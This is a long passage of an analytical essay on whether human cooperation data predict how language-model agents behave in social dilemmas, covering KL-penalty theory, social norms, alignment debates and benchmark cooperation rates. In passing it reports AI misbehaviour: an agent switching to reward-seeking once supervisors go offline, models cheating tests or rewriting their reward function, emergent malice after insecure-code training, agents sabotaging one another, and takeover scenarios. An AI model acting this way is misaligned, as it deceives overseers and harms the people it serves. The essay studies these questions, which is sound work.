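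Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, build a general objection on this kind of reasoning. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler ones more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people behave as the original predicts until some new event, and then do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Data from before the event fits both equally well. The variant takes longer to describe, and each extra bit halves its weight. With 20 extra bits, it keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, and an agent can act on it with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

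The theorem shows that whenever an event with a short description happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward while diverging little from the imitator, however well the people in the record behaved. For example, a trading agent could copy honest brokers until the first day all its supervisors are offline, then switch to pursuing reward. More data helps only very slowly, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

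The direction of the divergence is also a problem. Training an imitator limits the divergence of people's behaviour from the imitator's, and the penalty limits the divergence of the agent's behaviour from the imitator's. Neither limits the agent's divergence from people. If the agent behaves exactly like the imitator, and both do something once in a thousand times that people never do, the penalty is zero but the agent's divergence from people is infinite.

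Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and an agent starting from the same model played a teacher. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, but it could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With the 10-nat limit, it was silent much of the time. The agent used most of its allowed divergence early, and staying silent after that added little more. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent.

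With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could always behave in a way that the original model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing in even that small a share of real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model that imitated them. This supports part of their argument but does not confirm the theorem, which concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, and a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe. But an agent can stop behaving like people without becoming dangerous, and that is enough to undermine predictions about its cooperation based on human data.

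The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability that action has under any plausible hypothesis about people, and it asks a person for help when the hypotheses disagree. An agent that stays close to this imitator will, with high probability, also stay close to the people being imitated. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, and the agent would sometimes have to wait for a person to answer.

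Others question whether imitation is the weak point. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter suggests that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. Another replies that rewards extrapolate further, since it makes sense to reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps that no person would have taken. That reply may be right about what is useful, but it weakens the case for predicting agents from human data, because records of how people usually reach a goal are a poor guide to an agent that reaches it by unusual means.

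*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defends keeping an agent close to the old policy but changes what the penalty measures. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent whose reward partly reflected the cost of insulin gave slightly less at each step. Its actions remained close to the old policy's, but the patient's glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the agent reaches each situation. They also use chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster than KL when the agent does something the old policy rarely did.

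With this penalty, there is a proven lower bound on how much the agent improves by the designers' real standard, provided that the reward and the real standard agree reasonably well on the old policy's behaviour. In the diabetes simulation, the old policy scored −72.6 on the real standard, where higher is better. Training without a penalty lowered the score to −599. Training with the usual penalty gave −73.4, and with the new one −47.6.

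This only partly answers the objection. The guarantee covers agents that keep to situations the old policy sometimes reaches, whereas Cohen and colleagues are worried about situations that have never occurred. The guarantee also compares the agent with the imitator rather than with people. Still, it suggests a useful test for machine negotiators, which is to compare the situations that agents and people reach as well as their individual moves. An agent that is slightly stingier than a person in each round may look human move by move but end up in constant mutual retaliation that people would have avoided.

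Another approach is to fix the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give cautious scores and found that the agent then did better without any penalty. Its win rate rose from 36.0 to 40.8 per cent, and its divergence from the starting policy from 11.6 to 114. An agent can evidently improve by its designers' standard while moving much further from its starting policy. If developers take this approach, good behaviour will depend less on resembling people, and human data will be less useful for predicting it.

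### Unfinished training and habits that spread

The formula describes the end point of training with a penalty, but many developers no longer use a penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave it out. Lambert's own team tried a small penalty when training an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final recipe.

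Without a penalty, the time at which training stops does much of the same work. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare reward training to natural selection, in which each type grows or shrinks according to how its success compares with the average. In the simplest version of that process, the logarithm of the odds of cooperating changes at a constant rate, so that after time *t*

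new odds = old odds × exp(−Δ*t*).

This is the earlier formula with *t* in place of 1/β. The table's rows for Δ/β of 1, 2 and 4 can therefore also describe one model at three successive points in training, as the value in the table falls towards zero. Real training does not follow such a neat curve, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at the same divergence.

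The size of the reward difference determines where training ends if there is a penalty, but only how fast training proceeds if there is none. Without a penalty, where it ends depends only on the sign of the difference. Rad and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model that learned to write Python code from unreliable pass-or-fail marks. The model improved as long as correct programs passed more often than faulty ones, and got worse when faulty programs passed more often. By the same reasoning, raters who approve 55 per cent of cooperative answers and 45 per cent of selfish ones would eventually push a model towards full cooperation, although it would take much longer than with raters who always approve cooperation.

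Developers stop training well before it converges, and reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly near its starting point anyway. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that training a model on its own answers reached the same performance on a new task as training it on prepared examples, with less divergence from the original model. The size of this divergence also predicted how much of its earlier abilities the model lost. A habit of cooperating might therefore survive training on mathematics, where the reward depends only on correct answers.

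The formula would predict that, because Δ is zero. But it treats each situation separately, whereas a network uses the same internal settings for all of them, so a reward in one task can change behaviour in another. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to say, in unrelated conversations, that it wanted to harm people. Their explanation is that training changes which character the model plays, and a programmer who quietly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in general. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since following an instruction is not evidence of malice.

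The two dealers from the start of this section show how this could affect cooperation. Suppose developers train a model on sales conversations in which it misleads customers, and a sharp dealer is three times as likely as a fair one to talk like that. If the model was equally likely to act as either dealer before training, it is now three times as likely to act as the sharp one. Its cooperation rate in an unrelated game falls from 37 to about 24 per cent, although no one rewarded defection in that game. If the prompts had asked for a demonstration of misleading sales talk, both dealers might have been equally likely to provide one, and the rate would have stayed at 37 per cent. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains, so calculations like this one are a better guide to the direction in which a habit may spread than to how far it will spread.

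## How social norms differ from a designed objective

A market trader deals fairly partly because cheated customers may not come back, neighbouring traders gossip, and the trader would feel ashamed if someone found a false weight on the scales. A language model that plays a fair dealer has learned from text about such people, and its developers have then trained it to increase a score. It may have learned to act like the trader without the customers, gossip or shame that help keep the trader honest.

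### How norms work on people

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that others will follow it and that others think people ought to follow it (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, *Game theoretic accounts of norms*). Someone at a bus stop joins the back of the queue because other people are queuing and would resent a queue-jumper. If everyone is pushing to get on, the same person may push too, because they no longer expect others to queue.

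According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people act on their beliefs about what is right only if they expect others to conform and prefer to conform when others do. A person who thinks littering is wrong may still drop a wrapper in a filthy street. The ratings that developers use in training can therefore show what raters approve of without showing when they would act on it.

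A norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game. Take the payoffs in the first section's table, and suppose that defecting against a cooperator also costs a player *g* points in guilt or disapproval, while defecting against a defector costs nothing extra. A player who expects a share *q* of partners to cooperate earns 3*q* on average by cooperating and (5 − *g*)*q* + (1 − *q*) by defecting. Cooperating is better when

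*q*(*g* − 1) > 1.

If *g* is 3, the player should cooperate when more than half of the partners are likely to cooperate. If *g* is 5, a quarter is enough, and if *g* is 2 or less, no share is large enough. When *g* is large enough, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so what people do depends on what they expect each other to do.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a fixed bonus of *b* points for cooperating. The agent gets 3*q* + *b* by cooperating and 4*q* + 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate when *b* is greater than *q* + 1. A bonus above 2 points produces constant cooperation. With a bonus of 1.5, the agent does best to cooperate when it expects fewer than half of its partners to cooperate, and to defect when it expects more than half to. A person with a *g* of 3 does the reverse. If each spends half the time among mostly cooperative partners and half among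 mostly selfish ones, both cooperate 50 per cent of the time, but the agent does so among the selfish partners and the person among the cooperative ones.

Reputation and punishment also help to sustain norms. In *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), the Centre for Human Progress, a research organisation, summarises evidence that people sustain cooperation more easily when defection is visible and has consequences. Punishers usually lose something themselves, as in the public goods experiments where people paid to reduce one another's earnings, so enforcing a norm is itself a cooperation problem. The same sanctions also uphold food taboos, dress codes and some harmful customs, so following norms faithfully does not always mean cooperating.

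Guilt and pride can influence people even when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's reward system with AI safety in mind, traces both feelings to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. This drive makes it feel good when someone seems pleased with us and bad when they seem displeased. Imagining the other person's reaction comes to have the same effect, so someone alone with an open till can feel proud of leaving the money there. Byrnes attributes the drive to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but this is still a hypothesis.

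A reader of Byrnes's *Social drives 2* objected that a wish for approval can sustain a norm but cannot explain how people started enforcing it. Byrnes called this good pushback and suggested social patterns first arise for other reasons. If so, machines with a drive for approval but no inherited norms might have nothing to approve of.

### Machines as such, or present designs?

In present designs, the reward for solving a mathematics problem does not depend on what anyone else is doing, and neither does a flat bonus for cooperating. A developer could make the bonus depend on how often the partner cooperates, which would reproduce part of what a norm does. It is harder to include the agent's beliefs about what others expect of it, because most reward functions measure only behaviour. Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, and expects the robot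 to develop a desire to be noticed following them, but not to take pride in following them. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write Approval Reward into a machine.

Expectations can also enter training without anyone writing them down. Raters bring their own sense of how one ought to behave, and human writing is full of people worrying about what others will think. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concludes that language models have inherited the content of human norms, but not necessarily the disposition to act on them. The expectations reflected in the ratings stay fixed once developers have collected them. A trader soon notices when a market's customs change, but a reward model keeps scoring by the old customs until someone retrains it. An agent may still adapt if its prompt describes the change.

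Designers also decide whether an agent has a lasting identity. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Suppose that partners cooperate only with agents that have a clean record, and that each round has a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another. Steady cooperation then earns 12 points on average, and defecting earns 8 if the agent's record follows it, the same as with a partner who never forgives a defection. If the agent can always return under a new name, defecting once and then cooperating earns 5 + 0.75 × 12, or 14. Defecting once earns more on average when the chance of getting a new name exceeds two thirds.

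An agent could escape a bad reputation by switching to a new account, as some people do by moving to another town. Operators could prevent this by giving each agent one permanent account, and the companies that run agents already have reputations to protect. But a permanent record affects an agent's choices only if the agent's training or instructions make the record matter. An agent that keeps no memory between deals and pursues only the outcome of the current one has no reason to protect its reputation.

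Anyone with access to a software agent's files can copy it, though operators can restrict that access. Copies can change what people expect of one another. For example, a newcomer might join a market where 60 of 100 traders deal fairly, and cooperate only if more than half of the others do. If one operator adds 50 copies of a dishonest agent, the share of fair traders falls from 60 to 40 per cent, and the newcomer starts cheating. Adding 50 honest copies instead would raise the share to 73 per cent. Since copies tend to make nearly the same choice, a flaw they share can also break a norm in many places at once.

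The effect of copying an agent on reputation depends on whether the copies share a public record. If they do, one copy's dishonesty loses all of them future business, so the operator has a stronger reason to keep them honest than a lone trader has to be honest. If each copy has its own record, the operator can cheat with one, delete it and carry on with the rest.

Punishment may have no lasting effect on an artificial agent. A typical language model's weights do not change while it plays a game, so it does not learn permanently from losing points. The threat of a fine can still affect its choices, because its training data describes people who avoid fines. Developers can also retrain an agent that misbehaves, but retraining changes the agent directly and need not work as a threat. These limits apply to current designs, and a developer could build an agent that keeps learning from its losses.

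Machines could have an advantage in enforcing norms. Human groups often struggle to find someone willing to take on the burden of punishing. The Centre for Human Progress points out that among artificial agents, the design determines who takes it on, so an operator could run agents whose only job is enforcement. Somebody would still have to check the enforcers. Byrnes argues that human institutions depend on most people following rules without supervision. For example, a householder with a burglar alarm trusts the alarm company, and could hardly guard against everyone who might betray that trust. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes current AI systems as unconstrained by social norms and institutions. Institutions for machines may therefore need much closer supervision than the human ones they copy.

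The last difference is that social norms usually operate between people of roughly equal power, who can shame, avoid or outvote one another. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides of whether norms would survive without this balance. His pessimistic side notes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable agent could find lies that nobody would ever detect, so that picture would no longer deter it.

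The optimistic reply is that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom will expose them. The pessimistic answer is that people do start to behave badly or irrationally when they have unchecked power or no social contact. The optimistic response is that this may not always happen, since Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. These examples are anecdotes, and Byrnes reports going back and forth between the two sides for a long time.

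An imbalance of power between agents and people depends on how capable the agents become and what people let them control. It is not inherent in machines and does not follow from present designs alone. A seller can walk away from a buyer's agent haggling over a used car, but a confused elderly person can offer almost no resistance to the same agent managing their finances. Human data from games between equals would poorly predict the agent's behaviour in the second case, even if the agent were a perfect copy of a person.

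### Is human kindness evidence about machines?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that anyone who wants machines to care about people should study human minds, the only intelligent minds known to do so. Evolution produced kindness indirectly, through a learning process that draws on each person's experience and fairly reliably leads them to care about others. There must be a mechanism, even if nobody has fully described it yet. Engineers may be able to use it in systems more capable than people, just as the principles of bird flight apply to aircraft that can lift far more than any bird.

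Critics replied that human kindness depends on rough equality, and that people treat animals badly. One reader, a vegan, answered that some people care about much weaker creatures, and that researchers should find out why. Turner's argument shows that a learning process can produce kindness, but not that training a model to predict text and then to raise a score can do so. It is therefore a better reason to study how kindness is learned than to predict that artificial agents will be kind.

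In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Nate Soares argues that wanting other minds to flourish, however strange, is a human value that other minds need not share. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepts that such values may not come free, but thinks a powerful AI would probably retain a little care for people. He argues that humans, the only example so far of powerful minds, devote well over a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. Language models learn by imitating humans, and training often rewards them for being kind. He sees nothing in this process that selects strongly against a very small amount of kindness.

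Even a little kindness matters in this argument because an AI would give up so little by sparing people. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Christiano still thinks that an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and concedes that an AI would eventually stop being kind after enough training in which kindness was a serious liability. The formula for adding a reward to an imitator gives the same result.

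The dispute is mostly about human survival, and its conclusions don't apply well to cooperation rates. An agent that devoted a millionth of its resources to others would give away a thousandth of a penny in a dictator game played for £10. Christiano could therefore be entirely right even if agents appeared completely selfish in every experiment.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky answer arguments like Christiano's by saying that there are many ways to care about people a little, and that most would turn out badly. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever. Christiano finds this unconvincing because ordinary people who discover that someone hates their help try to help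 in a different way. Another participant in the discussion asked why an AI that picked up a trace of human kindness would not also pick up a trace of human cruelty. That objection also applies to games, because people in some cities paid to punish players who had given more than they themselves had given.

Human norms might also reach machines through the characters that models play, as in the account by Marks and colleagues. The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed an earlier version, which calls such models simulators. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes Janus's definition, in which a text-predicting model can generate sequences of events by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions. A fair dealer in a story worries about what customers think, so a believable continuation has the dealer respond to their opinions. The model could then respond as a person following the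 norm would, without having any social drive of its own.

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model can learn to predict people without becoming like them. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She might become very good at it without getting drunk, and getting drunk would make her predictions worse. People predict an angry friend partly by letting themselves feel some of the anger, which works because their brains are alike. A language model doesn't start with anything like a human brain, so it can't use this shortcut.

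The comparison with an actress works better for feelings than for behaviour. An actress who plays a generous trader and hands over her own money has been generous, whatever she feels. It is also not obvious that a readiness to return favours would spoil a model's predictions as drunkenness would. The argument does matter in situations that no script covers, because a convincing performance is little evidence of what the performer will do after it ends.

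In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares describes how a machine might lose any kindness it acquired. An agent could be kind to particular people but recommend ruthless choices when reasoning about game theory in general. If it noticed the inconsistency, it might decide that the theory was right and drop the kindness. Some models already justify defection as the "dominant strategy", which makes this easy to imagine, although repeating a textbook is not the same as revising one's values. Soares also points out that kindness is only one way to win allies. An agent could get the same benefits by building a reputation for honesty or making its reasoning easy to inspect. Such an agent might cooperate as often as a person but for different reasons, so it might stop cooperating in different circumstances.

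Byrnes's position depends on how developers build the agent. Language models imitate people who have Approval Reward, so they show some of the behaviour it produces. Byrnes answers "Beats me" when asked whether that behaviour will last as models become more capable. He is confident that agents that learn by reinforcement without human data will not have Approval Reward unless programmers include it. Language-model agents and agents trained on reward alone could therefore behave very differently in the same game.

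A machine with the right drives might still apply them to the wrong partners. Byrnes suggests that people recognise one another through innate responses to faces, voices and ways of moving. People reliably sympathise with their families but not with bacteria, and they disagree about flies. A machine might care about teddy bears or ignore a person who communicates only by text. Two artificial negotiators have no faces, so human data on sympathy is a poor guide to how they would treat each other.

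### Does an agent want its reward?

Turner argues that a trained agent need not want its reward, although people on both sides often talk as if it does. In common forms of reinforcement learning, the reward only adjusts the agent's settings. If a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever routines the robot was using to find and pick up rubbish. It would strengthen a habit of seeking button presses only if the robot was already seeking them. A robot that understood the button might even avoid it, because pressing it could train the robot to stop clearing rubbish.

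On this view, an agent that earned rewards for returning favours could keep returning them after the rewards stopped. Byrnes's robot, which wants others to notice it following the rules, would stop following them once nobody was looking. Both agents would behave identically during training, because following the rules always got them noticed.

Language models complicate Turner's argument because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already produce thoughts such as "this answer will please the grader", which reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner now accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it. Another objection is that the argument covers only agents that repeat what worked, not those that plan by predicting the reward from each option. Programs that play board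 games by searching through future moves come closer to pursuing reward directly, and people also plan their important decisions.

Some models cheat on programming tests, for example by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. This seems to contradict Turner, but he replies that finding a loophole in a task is different from wanting the reward itself, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The distinction matters for forecasting what an agent will do when rewards stop, but much less to a business partner, because an agent that keeps to the wording of a contract while defeating its purpose has defected regardless of its motive.

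### What each side should expect to see

Neither side has published predictions for laboratory games, but their arguments imply some.

| Test | If human norms carry over | If training copies only their surface |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has good reason to think nobody is watching | Cooperation falls a little | Cooperation falls to whatever level the training reward supports |
| The partner cannot retaliate | Some generosity remains | Generosity disappears unless training rewarded it |
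| Other players stop cooperating, then start again | Cooperation falls and recovers | The response varies with the wording of the prompt |
| The situation is unlike any that people have written about | Choices still follow the partner's behaviour | Choices become erratic or purely self-serving |

The last test is the most informative, because a good mimic could pass the others by copying what human writing says about how people act when they are alone or have power over someone. A good result on the first test would also be ambiguous, because the agent might suspect that an experimenter was watching.

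The two sides also disagree about what everyday behaviour shows. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations absent from the training data, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. It criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for dismissing this evidence on the grounds that developers train models to imitate people and to seem friendly. The criticism is partly fair, because friendly behaviour doesn't support a theory that predicts such behaviour right up to a catastrophe. But not plotting to kill everyone is a low standard for cooperation, and agents sabotaged one another's work when Anthropic gave them conflicting tasks on a shared computer.

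*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two. It treats hidden, inhuman drives as a real danger, but a less worrying one in systems of intermediate ability, which don't need long-term goals that people would want them to pursue to the limit. If that is right, an agent without human motives could still be a dependable partner in a limited task, and its record in similar tasks would predict its behaviour better than any record of human behaviour.

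Turner has proposed a more precise test, in which an agent chooses between completing a task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. If an agent chose the reward in more than 70 per cent of cases across varied tasks, and also tried to tamper with the reward signal, Turner would concede that ordinary training can produce a reward-seeker. The result would not count if developers had told the agent to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. Turner predicts that no such agent will emerge.

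## How often finished models cooperate, compared with people

Early tests of finished language models suggested that they cooperate at least as often as people. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against partners that cooperated with a fixed probability in each round. Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 mostly cooperated when their partner did so more than about 70 per cent of the time, and often kept cooperating after occasional defections. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time unless its partner always cooperated.

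The comparison with people was weak because Fontana and colleagues took the human data from published experiments in which people played other people, who could reward or punish them. The models' partners ignored everything the models did, so defecting always scored higher. The measured cooperation rate also depended on how much of the game the prompt showed. When it showed the full history, Llama 2 first learned to defect against a partner that always defected, but gradually returned to cooperating and did so in every round by the second half of the game. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting, and Fontana and colleagues used that setting for their results. They suspect that Llama 2 favours positive-sounding options and loses track of long prompts, so its cooperation may not reflect generosity.

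*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues) found much less forgiveness in GPT-4. It opened a ten-round game by cooperating, but after one defection by its partner it defected in every remaining round, even if the partner went back to cooperating. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made little difference. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when it was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, which also makes people more forgiving. But when it was told that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round.

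### What Affonso measured

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and guessing games as well as social dilemmas, for a total of 826,990 decisions. The models played similarly in games that reward coordination or reasoning about other players' guesses, but differed widely in how often they cooperated.

The cooperation rates of 1.5 to 71.5 per cent are averages over ten games, according to the supplementary data, although Affonso sometimes labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the games are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and three are public goods games. In the other three, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much, split a restaurant bill, or decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, where it is unclear what cooperating would mean. One of the prisoner's dilemmas gives 7 for exploiting a cooperator, so two players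 each average more by taking turns to exploit each other (3.5 a round) than by always cooperating (3 a round). The averages can still help compare models that played the same games against the same partners, but they do not measure the same thing as a human rate from the prisoner's dilemma alone.

The table gives Affonso's results for seven of the models, in per cent. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated just after its partner had cooperated or defected.

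| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
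| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Most of the 25 models, like people, cooperate much more often after a partner has cooperated than after a partner has defected. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash defect nearly all the time whatever the partner does. Only Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B reverses the human pattern, cooperating 14.3 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22.2 per cent after defection.

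Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperate just after their partner defects. But tit for tat never does either, and it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. Someone holding a grudge keeps defecting even after the partner has started cooperating again, so a reaction to the last move alone cannot show a grudge. Akata and colleagues used a better test, a partner that defects once and then cooperates.

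### How much depends on the partners

A reciprocating player's cooperation rate depends on its partner. In a ten-round game, tit for tat cooperates 100 per cent of the time with a partner who always cooperates, 10 per cent with one who always defects and about 55 per cent with one who tosses a coin. Affonso's nine frontier models (their developers' most capable) played only against fixed programs. The other sixteen models, which are mostly small and cheap, also played one another.

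Affonso's counts make it possible to estimate how much this matters. After the first round, a model's cooperation rate is

share of partners who just cooperated × rate after cooperation + share who just defected × rate after defection.

Opus 4.6's partners had just cooperated in 469 of 648 such rounds, or 72 per cent. The formula gives it a cooperation rate of 68.4 per cent, which matches the average of its rates for rounds 2 to 10. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, faced partners who had just cooperated half the time, and its rate comes to 36.9 per cent. If Opus 4.6 had faced Haiku's mix of partners and reacted to them as it did to its own, its rate would have been 48.8 per cent, and the gap between the two models would have shrunk from about 31 points to 12.

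The same calculation gives cooperation rates from about 2 to 49 per cent across all 25 models if their partners cooperate exactly half the time. Eighteen fall between 31 and 49 per cent. So most models differ much less than the raw figures suggest, although a few that almost always defect remain far below the rest.

The adjustment probably overcorrects, because a model that frequently defects makes reciprocating partners defect too, and so causes part of the difference in partners. The adjustment also assumes that a model's reaction to one move doesn't depend on earlier rounds. A fairer test would give every model the same set of partners and report its cooperation rate against each one.

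Playing against a copy of oneself pushes cooperation rates towards the extremes, because two reciprocators can keep repeating whichever move they both open with. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve downloadable models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with the payoffs in the first section's table. Two models cooperated 0 and 7 per cent of the time, and the other ten between 73 and 100 per cent. None fell within the range of 20 to 50 per cent that Bin Tareaf took from human studies. A simple program that learns from its own payoffs, without any human text, cooperated 42 per cent of the time.

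Some of these rates also depended on how the choice was presented. Reversing the order of the two options lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs were the same. Affonso randomised the order and the labels, so a preference for the first option should largely cancel out in those results. But such a preference would still affect a company's negotiating agent if the agent always received the same prompt.

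### Choosing a human figure

The human figure of 37 per cent comes from single-round games, so it should be compared with models that also play a single round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports results for nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. All except GPT-4o, an older model, defected essentially every time.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, two of the eight, cooperated 39.8 and 56.8 per cent of the time respectively in Affonso's repeated games, which makes them look at least about as cooperative as people. But in the single-round game, which matches the human games most closely, they were far less cooperative than people. The two experiments used different prompts, so the number of rounds may not explain the whole difference.

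Models playing repeated games should be compared with people playing repeated games. In the data that Gao and Raffo used, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner. That is above Bin Tareaf's human range of 20 to 50 per cent, so a model that behaved as these people did could fail Bin Tareaf's test.

The closest match between human and machine conditions comes from de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. They gave models the instructions and cover story from their earlier experiment with people. Each player faced a scripted partner for 20 rounds. The partner's reputation, strategy and computer-generated facial expressions varied from game to game. Each of three older models played 702 games, chosen to be similar to the size of the human sample.

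Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 42.9 per cent. In the statistical analysis, which treated people as a fourth group, Claude 3.5 ranked highest and GPT-4o lowest, so people apparently fell in between. With the conditions matched, the older models look fairly human on average. But de Melo and colleagues also had the models play a game in which each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does, and the models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of their defections in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have come from misreading the payoffs, which could partly explain why their average looks human.

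Three newer models, which reason in writing before they answer, always cooperated in that easier game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4 per cent and Gemini 3 52.3 per cent. The models cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous scripted partners and 17.7 per cent with exploitative ones. The overall average was about 54 per cent because half of the partners were of each kind. If three quarters had been generous, the same behaviour would have produced a rate of about 73 per cent.

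By the time this study appeared in October 2026, the companies had already replaced the models in it. The record of past versions gives little reason to assume that the new models cooperate at similar rates.

### Companies and generations

Affonso reports opposite trends at two companies. At OpenAI, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. At Google, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. All five models were in the group that played one another, so different partners do not explain the trends.

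Newer OpenAI models do cooperate less, but Affonso's figure of a 33-fold fall compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano. Nano models are smaller than Mini models of the same generation, so the comparison mixes the effects of age and size. Among the Mini models alone, the cooperation rate fell eightfold, from 50.3 to 38.5 and then to 6.3 per cent. The defection rate nearly doubles between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50 to 94 per cent, so Affonso is wrong to warn that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

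The larger and later models do not continue either trend, so extending the trends would have given wrong forecasts for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent, so the rate more than doubled within a generation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7 per cent. Each of these four models played between 56 and 90 cooperation games, enough to make differences this large unlikely to be chance.

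The headline 48-fold difference is also between a very small OpenAI model and Anthropic's flagship. Ratios are unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3 per cent of the time, it would have been almost as uncooperative, but the difference would have been 24-fold. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are a fairer pair because they are both large and both faced only the fixed programs. Their cooperation rates differ by 23 percentage points.

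The published rates support a weaker claim than Affonso's conclusion that the company that trained a model predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation. The seven company labels account for about 40 per cent of the variance between the 25 models' rates, but random labels in groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. The split between the nine frontier models and the other sixteen accounts for 36 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for a random split. The two groups differed in both capability and partners, so the data are not enough to separate these causes.

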